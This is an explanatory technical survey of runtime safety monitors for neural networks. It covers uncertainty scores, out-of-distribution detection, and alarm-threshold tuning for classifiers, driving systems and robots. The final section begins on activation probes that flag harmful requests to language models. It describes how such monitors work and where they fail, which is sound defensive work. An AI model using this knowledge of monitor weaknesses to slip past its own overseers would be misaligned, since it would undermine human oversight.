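The simplest monitor computes uncertainty from the classifier's own output. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, as it does with Q-values. Uncertainty is one minus the largest probability. For raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the uncertainty is 0.16. A designer can also use the gap between the two largest probabilities, or the entropy of all of them. The method needs only one pass through the network and has no settings besides the temperature, but a network can give one class a high probability even when the image is unlike anything in its training data.

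Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network many times on the same image. Dropout is a training technique that sets each neuron's output to zero with a fixed probability, which discourages the network from memorising its training data. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but leaving it on makes each pass use a different random part of the network, and disagreement between passes indicates uncertainty. If 15 of 20 passes label an image "truck" and five label it "plane", the variation ratio, which is the share of passes that disagree with the majority, is 0.25. The passes can also be combined by averaging their softmax values. The settings are the dropout probability, the number of passes and the rule for combining them.

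An ensemble replaces the passes with separately trained networks that start from different random weights. The monitor combines their outputs in the same ways. The ensemble's main setting is the number of networks, and each additional one requires a full training run.

Other monitors measure an image's distance from the training data. A nearest-neighbour monitor computes how far the image's activations in one layer are from those of the k closest training images. The designer has to choose the layer and k.

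### Monitors tested every tenth epoch

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, tested how monitors change while a classifier trains. They trained four networks (VGG16, DenseNet-121 and two Wide ResNets of different depths) on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Training lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the data. They saved each network every ten epochs and also kept its best version, for a total of 21 versions per network. The monitors had to distinguish CIFAR-10 test images from three other sets of 10,000 images each: objects from Tiny ImageNet, house numbers from SVHN, and random noise.

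Henriksson and colleagues compared the softmax score, ODIN and OpenMax as monitors. ODIN divides the raw scores by a temperature and makes a small change to the image that affects familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. OpenMax compares the image with statistics of the training set and adds a probability that it belongs to no known class. They searched 168 combinations of settings for ODIN and 50 for OpenMax, and kept one combination per network for all the saved versions.

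Over the course of training, the monitors improved on Tiny ImageNet roughly in line with the classifier's accuracy. Among the most accurate versions, however, accuracy poorly predicted how well the monitors performed. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, AUROC varied by up to 10 percent on Tiny ImageNet and 20 percent on SVHN. Among versions with more than 95 percent accuracy, the false-alarm rate at a detection rate of 95 percent ranged from 45 to 72 percent. Training loss did not predict these differences either. The softmax score varied even though it has no settings to tune, so poorly chosen settings could explain the variation only for ODIN and OpenMax.

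These ranges combine four networks and three monitors, so training time accounts for only part of the variation. Even among the best versions, AUROC on SVHN ranged from 0.835 (ODIN on the shallower Wide ResNet) to 0.972 (ODIN on DenseNet-121), and false-alarm rates on Tiny ImageNet ranged from 46 to 72 percent. The study trained each network only once.

The noise images give a cleaner comparison within one network. VGG16's monitors had no particular trouble with noise while its accuracy was between 85 and 92 percent, but they failed in later, more accurate epochs. For the most accurate version, which an engineer selecting on accuracy would keep, the AUROC was 0.33 with the softmax score and 0.06 with ODIN, far worse than random guessing (0.5). The noise activated the network more strongly than real photographs did, so the monitors gave it higher familiarity scores.

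### Neighbouring configurations

Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, studied smaller changes in more detail. They wanted a measure that covers the classifier and its monitor together, because a wrong label does no harm if the monitor rejects it. Supervised accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on only those images that the monitor accepts, meaning images with an uncertainty below the threshold t:

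supervised accuracy = (correct labels with uncertainty below t) / (all labels with uncertainty below t).

Rejecting nearly everything could raise this number, so Weiss and Tonella fixed the false-alarm rate. They chose the threshold t on ordinary validation images so that the monitor would reject about 1, 5 or 10 percent of correct labels. They also reported the acceptance rate, the share of all images that the monitor accepts.

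On handwritten digits, a single network with the softmax score and a 10 percent budget had an accuracy of 96 percent without the monitor. With the monitor, supervised accuracy was 99 percent and 88 percent of images were accepted. On corrupted digits, accuracy was 74 percent and supervised accuracy was 96 percent, but the monitor accepted only 48 percent of images. These figures imply that it caught about 93 percent of the errors but rejected about 38 percent of the correct labels. That false alarm rate is nearly four times the budget, and it cannot be determined from supervised accuracy alone.

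Weiss and Tonella then varied the number of training epochs from 1 to 200 and the number of samples, using up to 100 passes for dropout and up to 50 networks for ensembles. For each combination, they computed the mean and standard deviation of supervised accuracy over the surrounding 5-by-5 neighbourhood in the grid of settings. The neighbourhood of epoch 100 with 20 samples, for example, covers epochs 98 to 102 and 18 to 22 samples. For a single network, only the number of epochs varies.

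Neighbourhoods with high supervised accuracy usually had a low standard deviation. The correlation was statistically significant in 358 of 390 cases across different tasks, monitors, budgets and kinds of test data. It was often strong, at around −0.6 to −0.9 for many of the digit and CIFAR-10 monitors. One clear exception was a single network classifying traffic signs with a 1 percent budget, where it was close to zero.

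Once a team has found a configuration with high supervised accuracy, the exact epoch and number of samples usually matter less. About 20 samples gave nearly the same supervised accuracy as many more. The variation ratio needs more samples because it can take only as many values as there are samples. If all 20 networks agree on 96 percent of the correctly labelled images, rejecting every image with a dissenting vote gives a false-alarm rate of 4 percent. If the allowed rate is 10 percent, no threshold can come close to it without rejecting every image.

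The finding gives weaker support for choosing between two good configurations. Accuracy rises quickly at the start of training and then levels off, so early neighbourhoods have low average accuracy and large differences between epochs. This alone could produce the negative correlation, even if the better of two late configurations were no more stable than the other. Repeating the calculation on only the last 100 epochs would show whether the correlation also holds late in training. The number of significant cases also overstates the evidence, because adjacent neighbourhoods share 20 of their 25 cells and most of the samples in one cell are reused in the next.

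The maps also show little about what happens after retraining. The learning rate and other training settings stayed fixed, and the total of 153 trained networks for three tasks implies 50 ensemble members and one dropout network per task. Weiss and Tonella compared monitors at equal false-alarm budgets, which requires resetting the threshold for each. A configuration could therefore show stable supervised accuracy but raise many more alerts if an engineer kept the old threshold.

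They found no overall winner among the monitors. Ensembles did best on average, but this depended on the rule for combining the networks. Over the three tasks with newly trained networks, an ensemble using the variation ratio had an average rank of 3.9 out of 11, and a single network with the softmax score had 5.1. The other three ensemble rules ranked between 6.2 and 7.8, and all four dropout rules ranked worse than the plain softmax score.

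### Wrong answers or unfamiliar images

Henriksson and colleagues tested whether monitors reject unfamiliar images, a task called out-of-distribution detection, while Weiss and Tonella tested whether monitors reject wrong labels. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that only rejecting wrong labels matters for safety, because a classifier can label an unfamiliar image correctly and mislabel a familiar one.

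In their brightness example, a network labelled 93.7 percent of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 80.4 percent after the images were brightened by a factor of 2. That is 630 errors on the 10,000 originals and 1,960 on the 10,000 bright images. A monitor that perfectly separated the bright images from the originals would have an AUROC of 1 for detecting unfamiliar images. It would reject all 10,000 bright images and so catch 76 percent of the errors, but the network had labelled about 80 percent of those images correctly.

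Training settings can also cause errors on familiar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a traffic-sign detector whose designers chose the hyperparameters that gave the highest overall score. The resulting model may never have learned one sign, even though it appears in the environment the car was built for.

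To test how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues combined three training sets, two network designs and nine kinds of unusual data into 54 scenarios. The unusual data included new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool the classifier. They first simulated a perfect detector of unusual data. With new classes, every label the classifier assigns is wrong by definition, but the detector still missed more than 7 percent of all errors in at least half of the scenarios because the classifier also made errors on ordinary images. The detector missed more errors with altered images and attacks.

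They then compared six real monitors on both targets, and the rankings differed. One, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the activations of the training images and rejects any image whose activations fall outside them. It caught the largest share of wrong labels but did not stand out in the same way at catching unusual data. For monitors with a threshold, they used the threshold that best balanced precision and detection on the test data, so the rankings reflect each monitor's best achievable performance.

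The target also affects which training images the monitor should learn from. For detecting unfamiliar data, it makes sense to include all of them. For detecting errors, Guérin and colleagues argue for leaving out the images the classifier gets wrong, since the monitor should reject images like these. One network misclassified only 127 of 50,000 images, but many of these were outliers that made the boxes much larger. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average detection rate for errors from 75 to 77 percent. Precision stayed at 68 percent after rounding, though a paired test found a slight decline. The gain is small but consistent across scenarios, and it requires no extra effort. Ferreira and colleagues adopt the same target in their survey and add that a monitor still needs a separate test for each kind of hazard, because one that catches errors on foggy images may miss them under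 attack.

A much larger study supports the distinction. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 monitors on 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network, all trained on ImageNet photographs. The table gives average AUROCs for three of the monitors. GRAM compares statistics of an image's activations in several layers with those of the training images.

| Monitor | Wrong labels vs. correct labels | Unfamiliar images vs. correct labels | Unfamiliar images vs. wrong labels |
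|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM is excellent at detecting unfamiliar images but no better than chance at detecting errors on familiar ones. The last column, where the softmax score looks worst, hardly matters for a system that should reject both unfamiliar images and misclassified familiar ones, because the system doesn't need to tell them apart. Researchers often count that result against the softmax score.

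### Training recipes since 2025

Krumpl and colleagues also provide the best recent test of the pattern Henriksson and colleagues reported. Their 56 networks had the same design and training images but different training recipes, including altered images, longer schedules and training against adversarial attacks. They retuned the monitors for each network on separate validation data, so outdated settings cannot explain the differences in the monitors' performance.

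Averaged over monitors, detection of unfamiliar images improved with classifier accuracy up to 76.2 percent, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level the correlation was −0.08, which is too weak to conclude that accuracy itself does harm but is good evidence that further gains in accuracy don't improve monitoring. The improvement below 76.2 percent also depends mostly on networks trained against adversarial attacks, and such training lowers accuracy.

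Mixup raises accuracy but can weaken monitors. It trains the network on blends of two images with blended labels, so an image that is 70 percent cat and 30 percent dog gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. According to Krumpl and colleagues, training recipes like this compress the network's activations into a smaller range, where familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Yet *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, reports that mixup improves probability calibration. A team that adopts mixup for better calibration could therefore end up with a monitor that misses more unfamiliar images.

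How much a training recipe matters depends on the monitor. In a variance decomposition, the kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34 percent of the variation in AUROC and the pairing of recipe and monitor for 21 percent, far more than either the recipe or the monitor by itself. Some of the highest-ranked monitors performed best with the original recipe, on which their developers had probably tuned them. ReAct, for example, cuts off unusually large activations, so a recipe that changes the size of activations makes it less effective. GRAM's AUROC was on average only 1.7 points lower than with the original recipe. For networks with heavily modified training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend monitors based on distances or activation statistics.

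Differences between network designs can be even larger. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) tested detectors on 11 ImageNet networks and found that the energy score, a common score computed from the raw class scores, had an AUROC of 0.90 on one network and 0.53 on another.

### Random seeds

The study by Krumpl and colleagues trained one network per recipe, so the seed could explain some of the differences. Other recent results suggest that the seed has little effect, at least on AUROC. *DUO* (2026), a monitor built on an image-generating model, had standard deviations over five seeds between 0.0004 and 0.017 on four datasets. *SpatialUQ* (2026) flags unreliable readings of chest X-rays, and its AUROC stayed between 0.783 and 0.790. In *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025), changing the monitor's own seed moved the average AUROC only between 94.0 and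 94.2 percent. Retraining the classifier had a larger effect, with a standard deviation of about half a point across three classifiers.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can change even when its AUROC is stable. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) examined models that find defects such as folds or blur in scanned tissue slides. The F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, hardly changed between seeds, but the false-alarm rate on clean slides did. According to the study, the seed affects a model's operating point, meaning its trade-off between missed defects and false alarms, rather than its quality.

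The effect was large enough to undermine a comparison between two versions of the model. One had a false-alarm rate 2.0 percentage points lower, and resampling the test slides suggested that the difference was real. But the standard deviation between seeds was 1.3 points, and the study proposes, as a rule of thumb, that researchers report only differences of at least about twice that standard deviation. The 2.0-point difference is below this threshold.

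If several networks are trained and the one with the best monitor is kept, its advantage may not carry over to new data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested this for a related safety measure, the share of images for which a proof guarantees that small disturbances cannot change the label. For networks that classify images of frost on Mars, the correlation between a seed's results on two test sets was only 0.31, so seeds that did well on the first set often did not do well on the second.

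### Settings of the score itself

Many monitors have settings that designers tune on examples of unfamiliar images, and the choice of examples can matter more than the seed. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned five monitors on three kinds of substitute examples: random noise, slightly altered training images, and classes withheld from training. For the last kind, they trained copies of the classifier without some of its classes and tuned the monitor to flag images from those classes. The table shows the AUROC for CIFAR-10 classifiers when the unfamiliar test images come from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes.

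| Monitor | Number of settings | Tuned on noise | Tuned on altered images | Tuned on withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ReAct | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ASH | 1 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| VRA | 3 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| PLF | 7 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The last four monitors reshape the network's activations before computing a score. The choice of tuning examples barely affected the nearest-neighbour monitor, while VRA lost 14 points when tuned on noise. A monitor with more settings can fit the wrong examples in more ways. In the worst case, PLF on a CIFAR-100 classifier had an AUROC for handwritten digits of 0.52 after tuning on noise and 0.79 after tuning on withheld classes.

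Tuning on withheld classes was the most reliable choice for the two monitors with several settings, but not in every test. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, PLF detected images of textures better when tuned on noise than on withheld classes (0.95 against 0.90). Tuning on withheld classes also requires training 50 additional classifiers for CIFAR-10 alone. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that some earlier studies tuned their settings on the test images themselves. Published results may therefore look better than those from any of these options.

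The choice of layer is often the most important setting for monitors that read a network's activations. *DUO* worked best with middle layers on CIFAR-100 and much worse with the output layer. The best layer can also depend on the hazard. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the best layer for detecting one kind of foreign object in an image was the worst for another.

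Their own experiments covered 40 monitors, including dropout and ensembles, with 3,795 combinations of settings and 25 seeds. Most monitors were better at detecting objects that resembled the features the classifier had learned to use. On a classifier for skin lesions, which are reddish, one distance-based monitor had an AUROC 31.5 percent higher for red ink marks than for black ones. A hospital that tuned and tested this monitor only on images with red ink would overestimate how well the monitor detects black ink, however many seeds the hospital tried.

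## Setting an alarm threshold before the hazard is known

Most users of safety monitors have to set a threshold before they have seen the hazard. Dang and colleagues explain that engineers who have examples of a hazard usually add them to the training data so that the model can handle it, which leaves the monitor to catch hazards for which nobody has collected examples. A designer can set the threshold using safe data alone, which controls the false-alarm rate but leaves the detection rate unknown. Alternatively, the designer can add stand-in hazards that are easy to collect or generate, and hope that a threshold that catches them also catches the real one.

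### Tuning with and without the hazard

Dang and colleagues tested both options on 24 monitors whose task was to reject wrong labels from image classifiers. The monitors covered three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains house numbers), two networks per dataset and four scores per network: the softmax score, the energy score, Outside-the-Box and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations are from the average of the nearest class.

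Each monitor faced nine hazards: three collections of images with new classes, three alterations (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three adversarial attacks. The researchers treated each hazard in turn as the target and tested the threshold on a mix of ordinary and target images. They chose the threshold on separate images: ordinary images alone, or ordinary images plus the target hazard, the other eight hazards, or all nine. The classifiers mislabelled between 7 and 27 percent of the ordinary images, so even those alone provided some errors for setting the threshold.

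The procedure tries every possible threshold and keeps the one with the best value of some measure. Dang and colleagues began with the F1 score, but in 116 of 864 experiments it selected a threshold that rejected every image. If 80 percent of the tuning images are errors, rejecting everything gives a detection rate of 100 percent and a precision of 80 percent, which is an F1 score of 0.89. They tried two remedies. One was to repeat images from the smaller group until errors and correct labels were roughly balanced. The other was to replace F1 with the g-mean,

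g-mean = √(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)),

which is zero when a monitor rejects everything.

Thresholds tuned with only the target hazard performed best over the 216 pairs of monitor and hazard. Adding the other eight hazards to the tuning set made the thresholds worse. With those eight included, leaving out the target made no significant difference, probably because the others outnumbered it.

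When the hazard was unknown, adding the other eight hazards as stand-ins helped if the threshold was tuned for balanced F1 and hurt if it was tuned for the g-mean. Dang and colleagues therefore compared the better version of each option, which was ordinary images with the g-mean against ordinary images plus stand-ins with balanced F1. Ordinary images alone gave a better g-mean on the test data and an F1 score that was not significantly different. Judging by the g-mean favours the option tuned for it, but the stand-ins had the same advantage on F1 and did not score significantly better. This is reasonable evidence for using ordinary images alone, although the tests are based on ranks and don't show how large the typical loss is.

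Stand-ins can move a threshold in the wrong direction, as one example from Dang and colleagues shows. They chose it because the options differed so much, so it is not typical. The Mahalanobis distance was used to detect a CIFAR-10 classifier's errors under one kind of adversarial attack, and its AUROC was 0.85 in every row.

| Tuning data | Detection (balanced F1) | False alarms (balanced F1) | Detection (g-mean) | False alarms (g-mean) |
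|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 97% | 45% | 91% | 32% |
| Ordinary images and target hazard | 91% | 32% | 88% | 29% |
| Ordinary images and other eight hazards | 94% | 35% | 61% | 16% |

The monitor gives high anomaly scores to many images in the other eight sets that the classifier labels correctly. Choosing the threshold by g-mean therefore led to a high value, so that these images would still be accepted, and detection fell to 61 percent.

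All the false-alarm rates in the table are too high for most uses. Papers on monitors usually set the threshold to accept 95 percent of correct labels. This rule gave fewer false alarms than tuning for the g-mean, but it did worse on both F1 and the g-mean. Neither measure reflects how much harm a miss or a false alarm does, so a designer who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent has little use for a threshold that maximises either one.

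### A threshold from safe driving

Self-driving cars make the problem harder because nobody knows the correct steering angle at each moment. A failure is visible only when the car leaves the road or hits something. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, a monitor that learns only from safe driving. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a camera image and then tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction error should be larger for images unlike those in the training data. SelfOracle averages this error over the last k frames so that a single odd frame does not trigger an alert.

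Stocco and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from safe driving. They set the threshold so that the area under the curve to its right equalled the target false-alarm rate. In their example, the average error is 0.038, and the threshold is about 0.056 for a target of 5 percent and 0.065 for 1 percent. The quantile rule would count actual safe cases instead. A fitted curve can supply thresholds for rates too low to estimate by counting, but only if its tail has the right shape.

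Five reconstruction networks were tested in a driving simulator with three steering networks, under added darkness, rain, snow and fog that were absent from the steering networks' training data. An alert counted as correct only if it came at least 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before the failure.

| Reconstruction network | AUROC | False alarms, normal weather (5% target) | False alarms, changed weather (5% target) | Detection (5% target) | Detection (1% target) |
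|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77% | 56% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 5.2% | 10.6% | 72% | 60% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 4.5% | 6.1% | 56% | 11% |
| Recurrent network | 0.915 | 0% | 0.7% | 10% | 4% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 4% | 0% |

The variational autoencoder detected 77 percent of failures and the recurrent network 10 percent, although they ranked the cases almost equally well. The recurrent network raised no false alarms in normal weather, where the target allowed 5 percent, so its threshold was much too high. In changed weather, the variational autoencoder's false-alarm rate was more than twice the target. It gave 1,027 false alerts and 405 correct ones, because much of the unfamiliar weather did not make the car fail.

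Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, computed the indicator from the steering network itself. They ran the network many times with dropout switched on, or ran an ensemble of separately trained copies, and used the variance of the steering angles as the uncertainty score. If five copies steer 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3 degrees, the variance is 0.24. If they steer −5, 0, 4, 9 and 2 degrees, the average is still about 2 degrees, but the variance is about 21.

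The researchers kept the highest score in each time window and fitted a gamma distribution to the maxima from sunny drives. They tried thresholds for five target false-alert rates between 0.001 and 5 percent. With one-second windows, a target of 5 percent means a false alert every 20 seconds on average, and 0.1 percent means one every 17 minutes. They also varied the dropout rate from 5 to 35 percent, the number of passes from 2 to 128 and the ensemble size from 2 to 120. The test data contained 265 failures, caused by extreme weather, moderate weather or faults the researchers had deliberately introduced when training the steering network.

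The table shows detection and precision at three distances from the failure, averaged over the three causes.

| Monitor | Target rate | Detection 1 / 2 / 3 s before | Precision 1 / 2 / 3 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 1% | 98 / 95 / 83% | 39 / 38 / 34% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.1% | 100 / 97 / 84% | 81 / 81 / 71% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.1% | 100 / 98 / 88% | 81 / 81 / 77% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 0.1% | 100 / 99 / 84% | 100 / 100 / 89% |
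| SelfOracle | 1% | 94 / 79 / 64% | 67 / 60 / 53% |

The three best dropout monitors all used the lowest dropout rate, 5 percent, and increasing the number of passes from 32 to 128 did not improve their precision. Ensembles were clearly better. Increasing the ensemble from 5 to 50 networks raised average precision from 78 to 96 percent but did not improve detection, and computing time per image rose from 2.5 to 17.7 milliseconds.

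Grewal and colleagues do not report realised false-alarm rates. The precision figures can't replace them because the paper is unclear about which drives they cover. It describes false alerts as coming from sunny drives in one place and precision as measured in anomalous conditions in another. Three seconds before a failure, the precision figures imply about two false alerts per correct one for dropout, and about one for every eight correct ones for the ensemble of 50.

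The thresholds also depended on the hazards more than the method suggests. The researchers used safe driving to set the threshold for each target rate, but they chose each monitor's target rate by its results on the same 265 failures. In Dang and colleagues' terms, this is partly tuning with the target hazard. It probably helped the ensembles little, since they did well at every target rate. The dropout monitors did worse at the stricter rates, so an engineer choosing a rate in advance could have ended up with a much weaker monitor.

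### What a longer window costs

Averaging over more frames suppresses isolated spikes but delays the alert. Suppose an indicator is 1 in safe driving and jumps to 4 when a hazard appears, and the threshold is 2. After m hazardous frames, the average over a window of k frames is 1 + 3m/k, which reaches the threshold when m is k/3. At 12 frames per second, a one-second window delays the alert by a third of a second, and a three-second window delays it by one second, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 13 metres.

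The designer can shorten the delay by lowering the threshold. Averages over a longer window vary less in safe driving, so a lower threshold gives the same false-alarm rate. If the frames were independent, this variation would shrink with the square root of k, and tripling the window would multiply the delay by only 1.7. Successive video frames look much alike, so the real factor should be closer to 3.

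Taking the maximum avoids this delay if the monitor checks it continuously instead of waiting for the window to end. However, a longer window makes a high value more likely even during safe driving. With ten independent frames in a window, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window requires about 0.1 percent per frame, so the threshold has to rise and weaker hazards go undetected. Grewal and colleagues used only the maximum because averages had given less promising results in earlier work.

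An alert's usefulness depends on how much time remains after it. According to earlier studies in the same simulator, three seconds are enough to prevent a failure at 30 miles per hour. Three seconds before a failure, the ensemble of 10 still detected every failure in extreme weather but only 79 percent in moderate weather, compared with 98 percent at two seconds. In SelfOracle's original tests, detection declined only slightly as the lead time increased to six seconds. Stocco and colleagues warn that their simulated weather changed gradually, so the images looked unusual long before the car was in trouble.

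Choosing a threshold is harder on recordings of real traffic. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counted false alarms by event rather than by alert, because one harmless situation can trigger several alerts in a row. Its monitor detected 34 to 54 percent of collision episodes at one false alarm every two minutes, and 71 to 84 percent at one every 30 seconds. The validation data covered only 50 minutes of driving, so the study could not measure detection at an acceptable false alarm rate, such as one per hour.

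A simulator can show whether a warning comes early enough. *Dual Stress* (2026), a study of a navigation monitor, replayed 85 collision scenarios with full braking from the moment of the alert, which prevented 82 of the collisions. The study had not yet compared this with equally hard braking at other times, so some of the benefit may come from braking in general rather than from the timing of the alert.

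Late alerts also reduce the number of false alarms a user can afford. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated this for simulated robot arms that stop and start over after an alert. If p is the share of runs that fail and d the detection rate, stopping pays off only when the false-alarm rate is below

f* = p/(1 − p) · d · (time saved per detected failure) / (cost of a false alarm).

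Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted a typical successful run as equivalent to a tenth of a reset. One monitor, which alerts when the arm has stopped making progress, detected 88 percent of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. Stopping at that point saved 0.09 resets, while each false alarm wasted the equivalent of 1.24. With 14 percent of runs failing, the limit on the false-alarm rate, f*, was 1.0 percent, and the monitor's rate was 7.3 percent. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the limit would be only about 3 percent. These limits depend on the assumed equivalence between runs and resets, but the monitor still did more harm than good when they counted a successful run as half a reset.

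### Safe thresholds on unfamiliar tasks

Robotics researchers now commonly set thresholds using successful runs alone. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports an average balanced accuracy of about 76 percent in simulation, using the best score for each task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that trigger no alert. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, this would mean detecting 57 percent of failures and missing 43 percent, which is still useful for a method that needs no failure data.

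*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) states explicitly that the formal guarantee covers only false alarms. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied its threshold unchanged to altered tasks and notes that the guarantee no longer holds there.

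Evidence on how well such thresholds transfer to new tasks is mixed. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that scores on successful runs looked similar for familiar and new tasks, and suggests that its thresholds transfer well. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tuned a monitor that reads a robot policy's internal activations to a 5 percent false-alarm rate, but on tasks held out from tuning the rate averaged 26.5 percent over three seeds. The monitor still ranked failures well. Both results can be correct because they concern different scores, but the second study measured false alarms directly, while the first relies mainly on the similarity of the score curves.

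Small calibration sets add to the uncertainty. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs per task and set the threshold at the highest score among them. That meets the 5 percent false-alarm target on average, but with so few runs, the true rate has a 14 percent chance of exceeding 10 percent.

When the alarm threshold is the highest score among the safe validation cases, the number of those cases sets the false-alarm rate. In *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of computer intrusion detectors, discarding part of one detector's safe validation data raised its median number of false positives from 2 to 464, although the model and test scores were unchanged.

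### Carrying model error into the alert

Safe data may also contain too few examples of the situations that lead to danger. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by raising the risk estimate where data are scarce. The method starts from a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves between states with certain probabilities and the monitor receives only noisy observations. In one example, a plane is about to land on a runway that ground vehicles cross, and sensors give the vehicles' approximate positions. The monitor calculates how likely each true state is, computes the probability of a collision within a set number of steps, and raises an alert if that probability exceeds a threshold.

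The transition probabilities come from simulated runs, so they are inaccurate for states that the system rarely visits. An interval hidden Markov model stores a lower and an upper bound for each probability. The monitor uses the highest risk that any model within these bounds gives.

All bounds start close to 0 and 1. Suppose the system has visited a state N times and moved from there to a particular next state k times. If the observed frequencies lie within the old bounds, the update for each bound is

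new bound = (n · old bound + k) / (n + N),

where n is the number of visits that the old bound counts for. With starting bounds of 0.01 and 0.99 and n = 10, a state that led to a collision in 3 of 50 visits gets bounds of 5 and 22 percent. A standard model would estimate the risk at 6 percent. If the threshold is 10 percent, only the interval monitor raises an alert. After 300 collisions in 5,000 visits, the bounds are 6.0 and 6.2 percent, and neither monitor does.

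The starting value of n is a hyperparameter. If n starts at 2, the upper bound after 50 visits is 9.6 percent, and the interval monitor raises no alert either. The monitor's risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor that knows the true model, provided the true probabilities lie within the bounds. Skurka and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data, but this does not guarantee that the bounds contain the true probabilities after a given number of runs.

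In a test with two moving robots, the standard monitor underestimated the risk in almost half of the observation sequences, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. Most of the underestimates were small, but in a model built to contain very rarely visited sections, the standard monitor sometimes rated high-risk sequences as low-risk.

Despite its extra caution, the interval monitor had a false-alarm rate close to the ideal monitor's in most tests, but it needed more computation. For a model with 2,161 states, a risk estimate took 20 milliseconds instead of 1.8, and learning took about 110 seconds instead of 9. On the two largest models, none of the methods came close to the ideal monitor.

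The bounds also do not protect against a hazard the model cannot represent. When the researchers hid some state variables from the learner, the convergence proof no longer applied. In a simplified game of snakes and ladders, the interval monitor then underestimated many risks, though fewer than the standard monitor did. The method therefore suits hazards a designer can describe but has rarely observed.

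### Safe data or stand-ins

Researchers disagree about stand-in hazards partly because they use them to tune different things. Mondal and colleagues tuned the score's settings, not the threshold, and judged the result by AUROC. They compared two kinds of stand-in: withheld training classes and the unfamiliar images that a standard benchmark supplies for tuning. Over five monitors and four image collections, the average AUROC with withheld classes was at most 3.4 points lower than with the benchmark's images, and sometimes higher. Stand-ins made from a designer's own training data therefore seem good enough for choosing a score's settings.

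Such tests are more realistic when the test set excludes the hazards used for tuning. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* tunes on unfamiliar images whose classes do not appear among the unfamiliar test images. Even so, the two sets may resemble each other more than either resembles the unfamiliar inputs a deployed system will receive.

When the hazard is unknown, the evidence favours setting the threshold on ordinary data. Stand-in hazards can move the threshold to the wrong place even if the AUROC stays the same, as in the adversarial example. But a threshold set on ordinary data can also fail when conditions change, as the false-alarm rates of 11.9 and 26.5 percent show. It would make sense to set the threshold on safe data from as many conditions as possible, including bad weather in which the car drives well, and to use stand-in hazards only to estimate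 the detection rate.

If a safety analysis has identified the likely hazard, examples of it belong in the tuning data. Dang and colleagues suggest that closely related hazards might also help, such as other adversarial attacks when the designer expects an attack. Their experiment does not rule this out, because only two of the eight stand-ins in each set were the same kind of hazard as the target.

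## Language-model monitors tested across their own settings

Companies that run language models also have to set alert thresholds for hazards they have only partly seen. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. One common kind of monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on these activations to estimate, for example, whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack.

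The simplest version is a linear probe. It averages the activations over all tokens in the prompt, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

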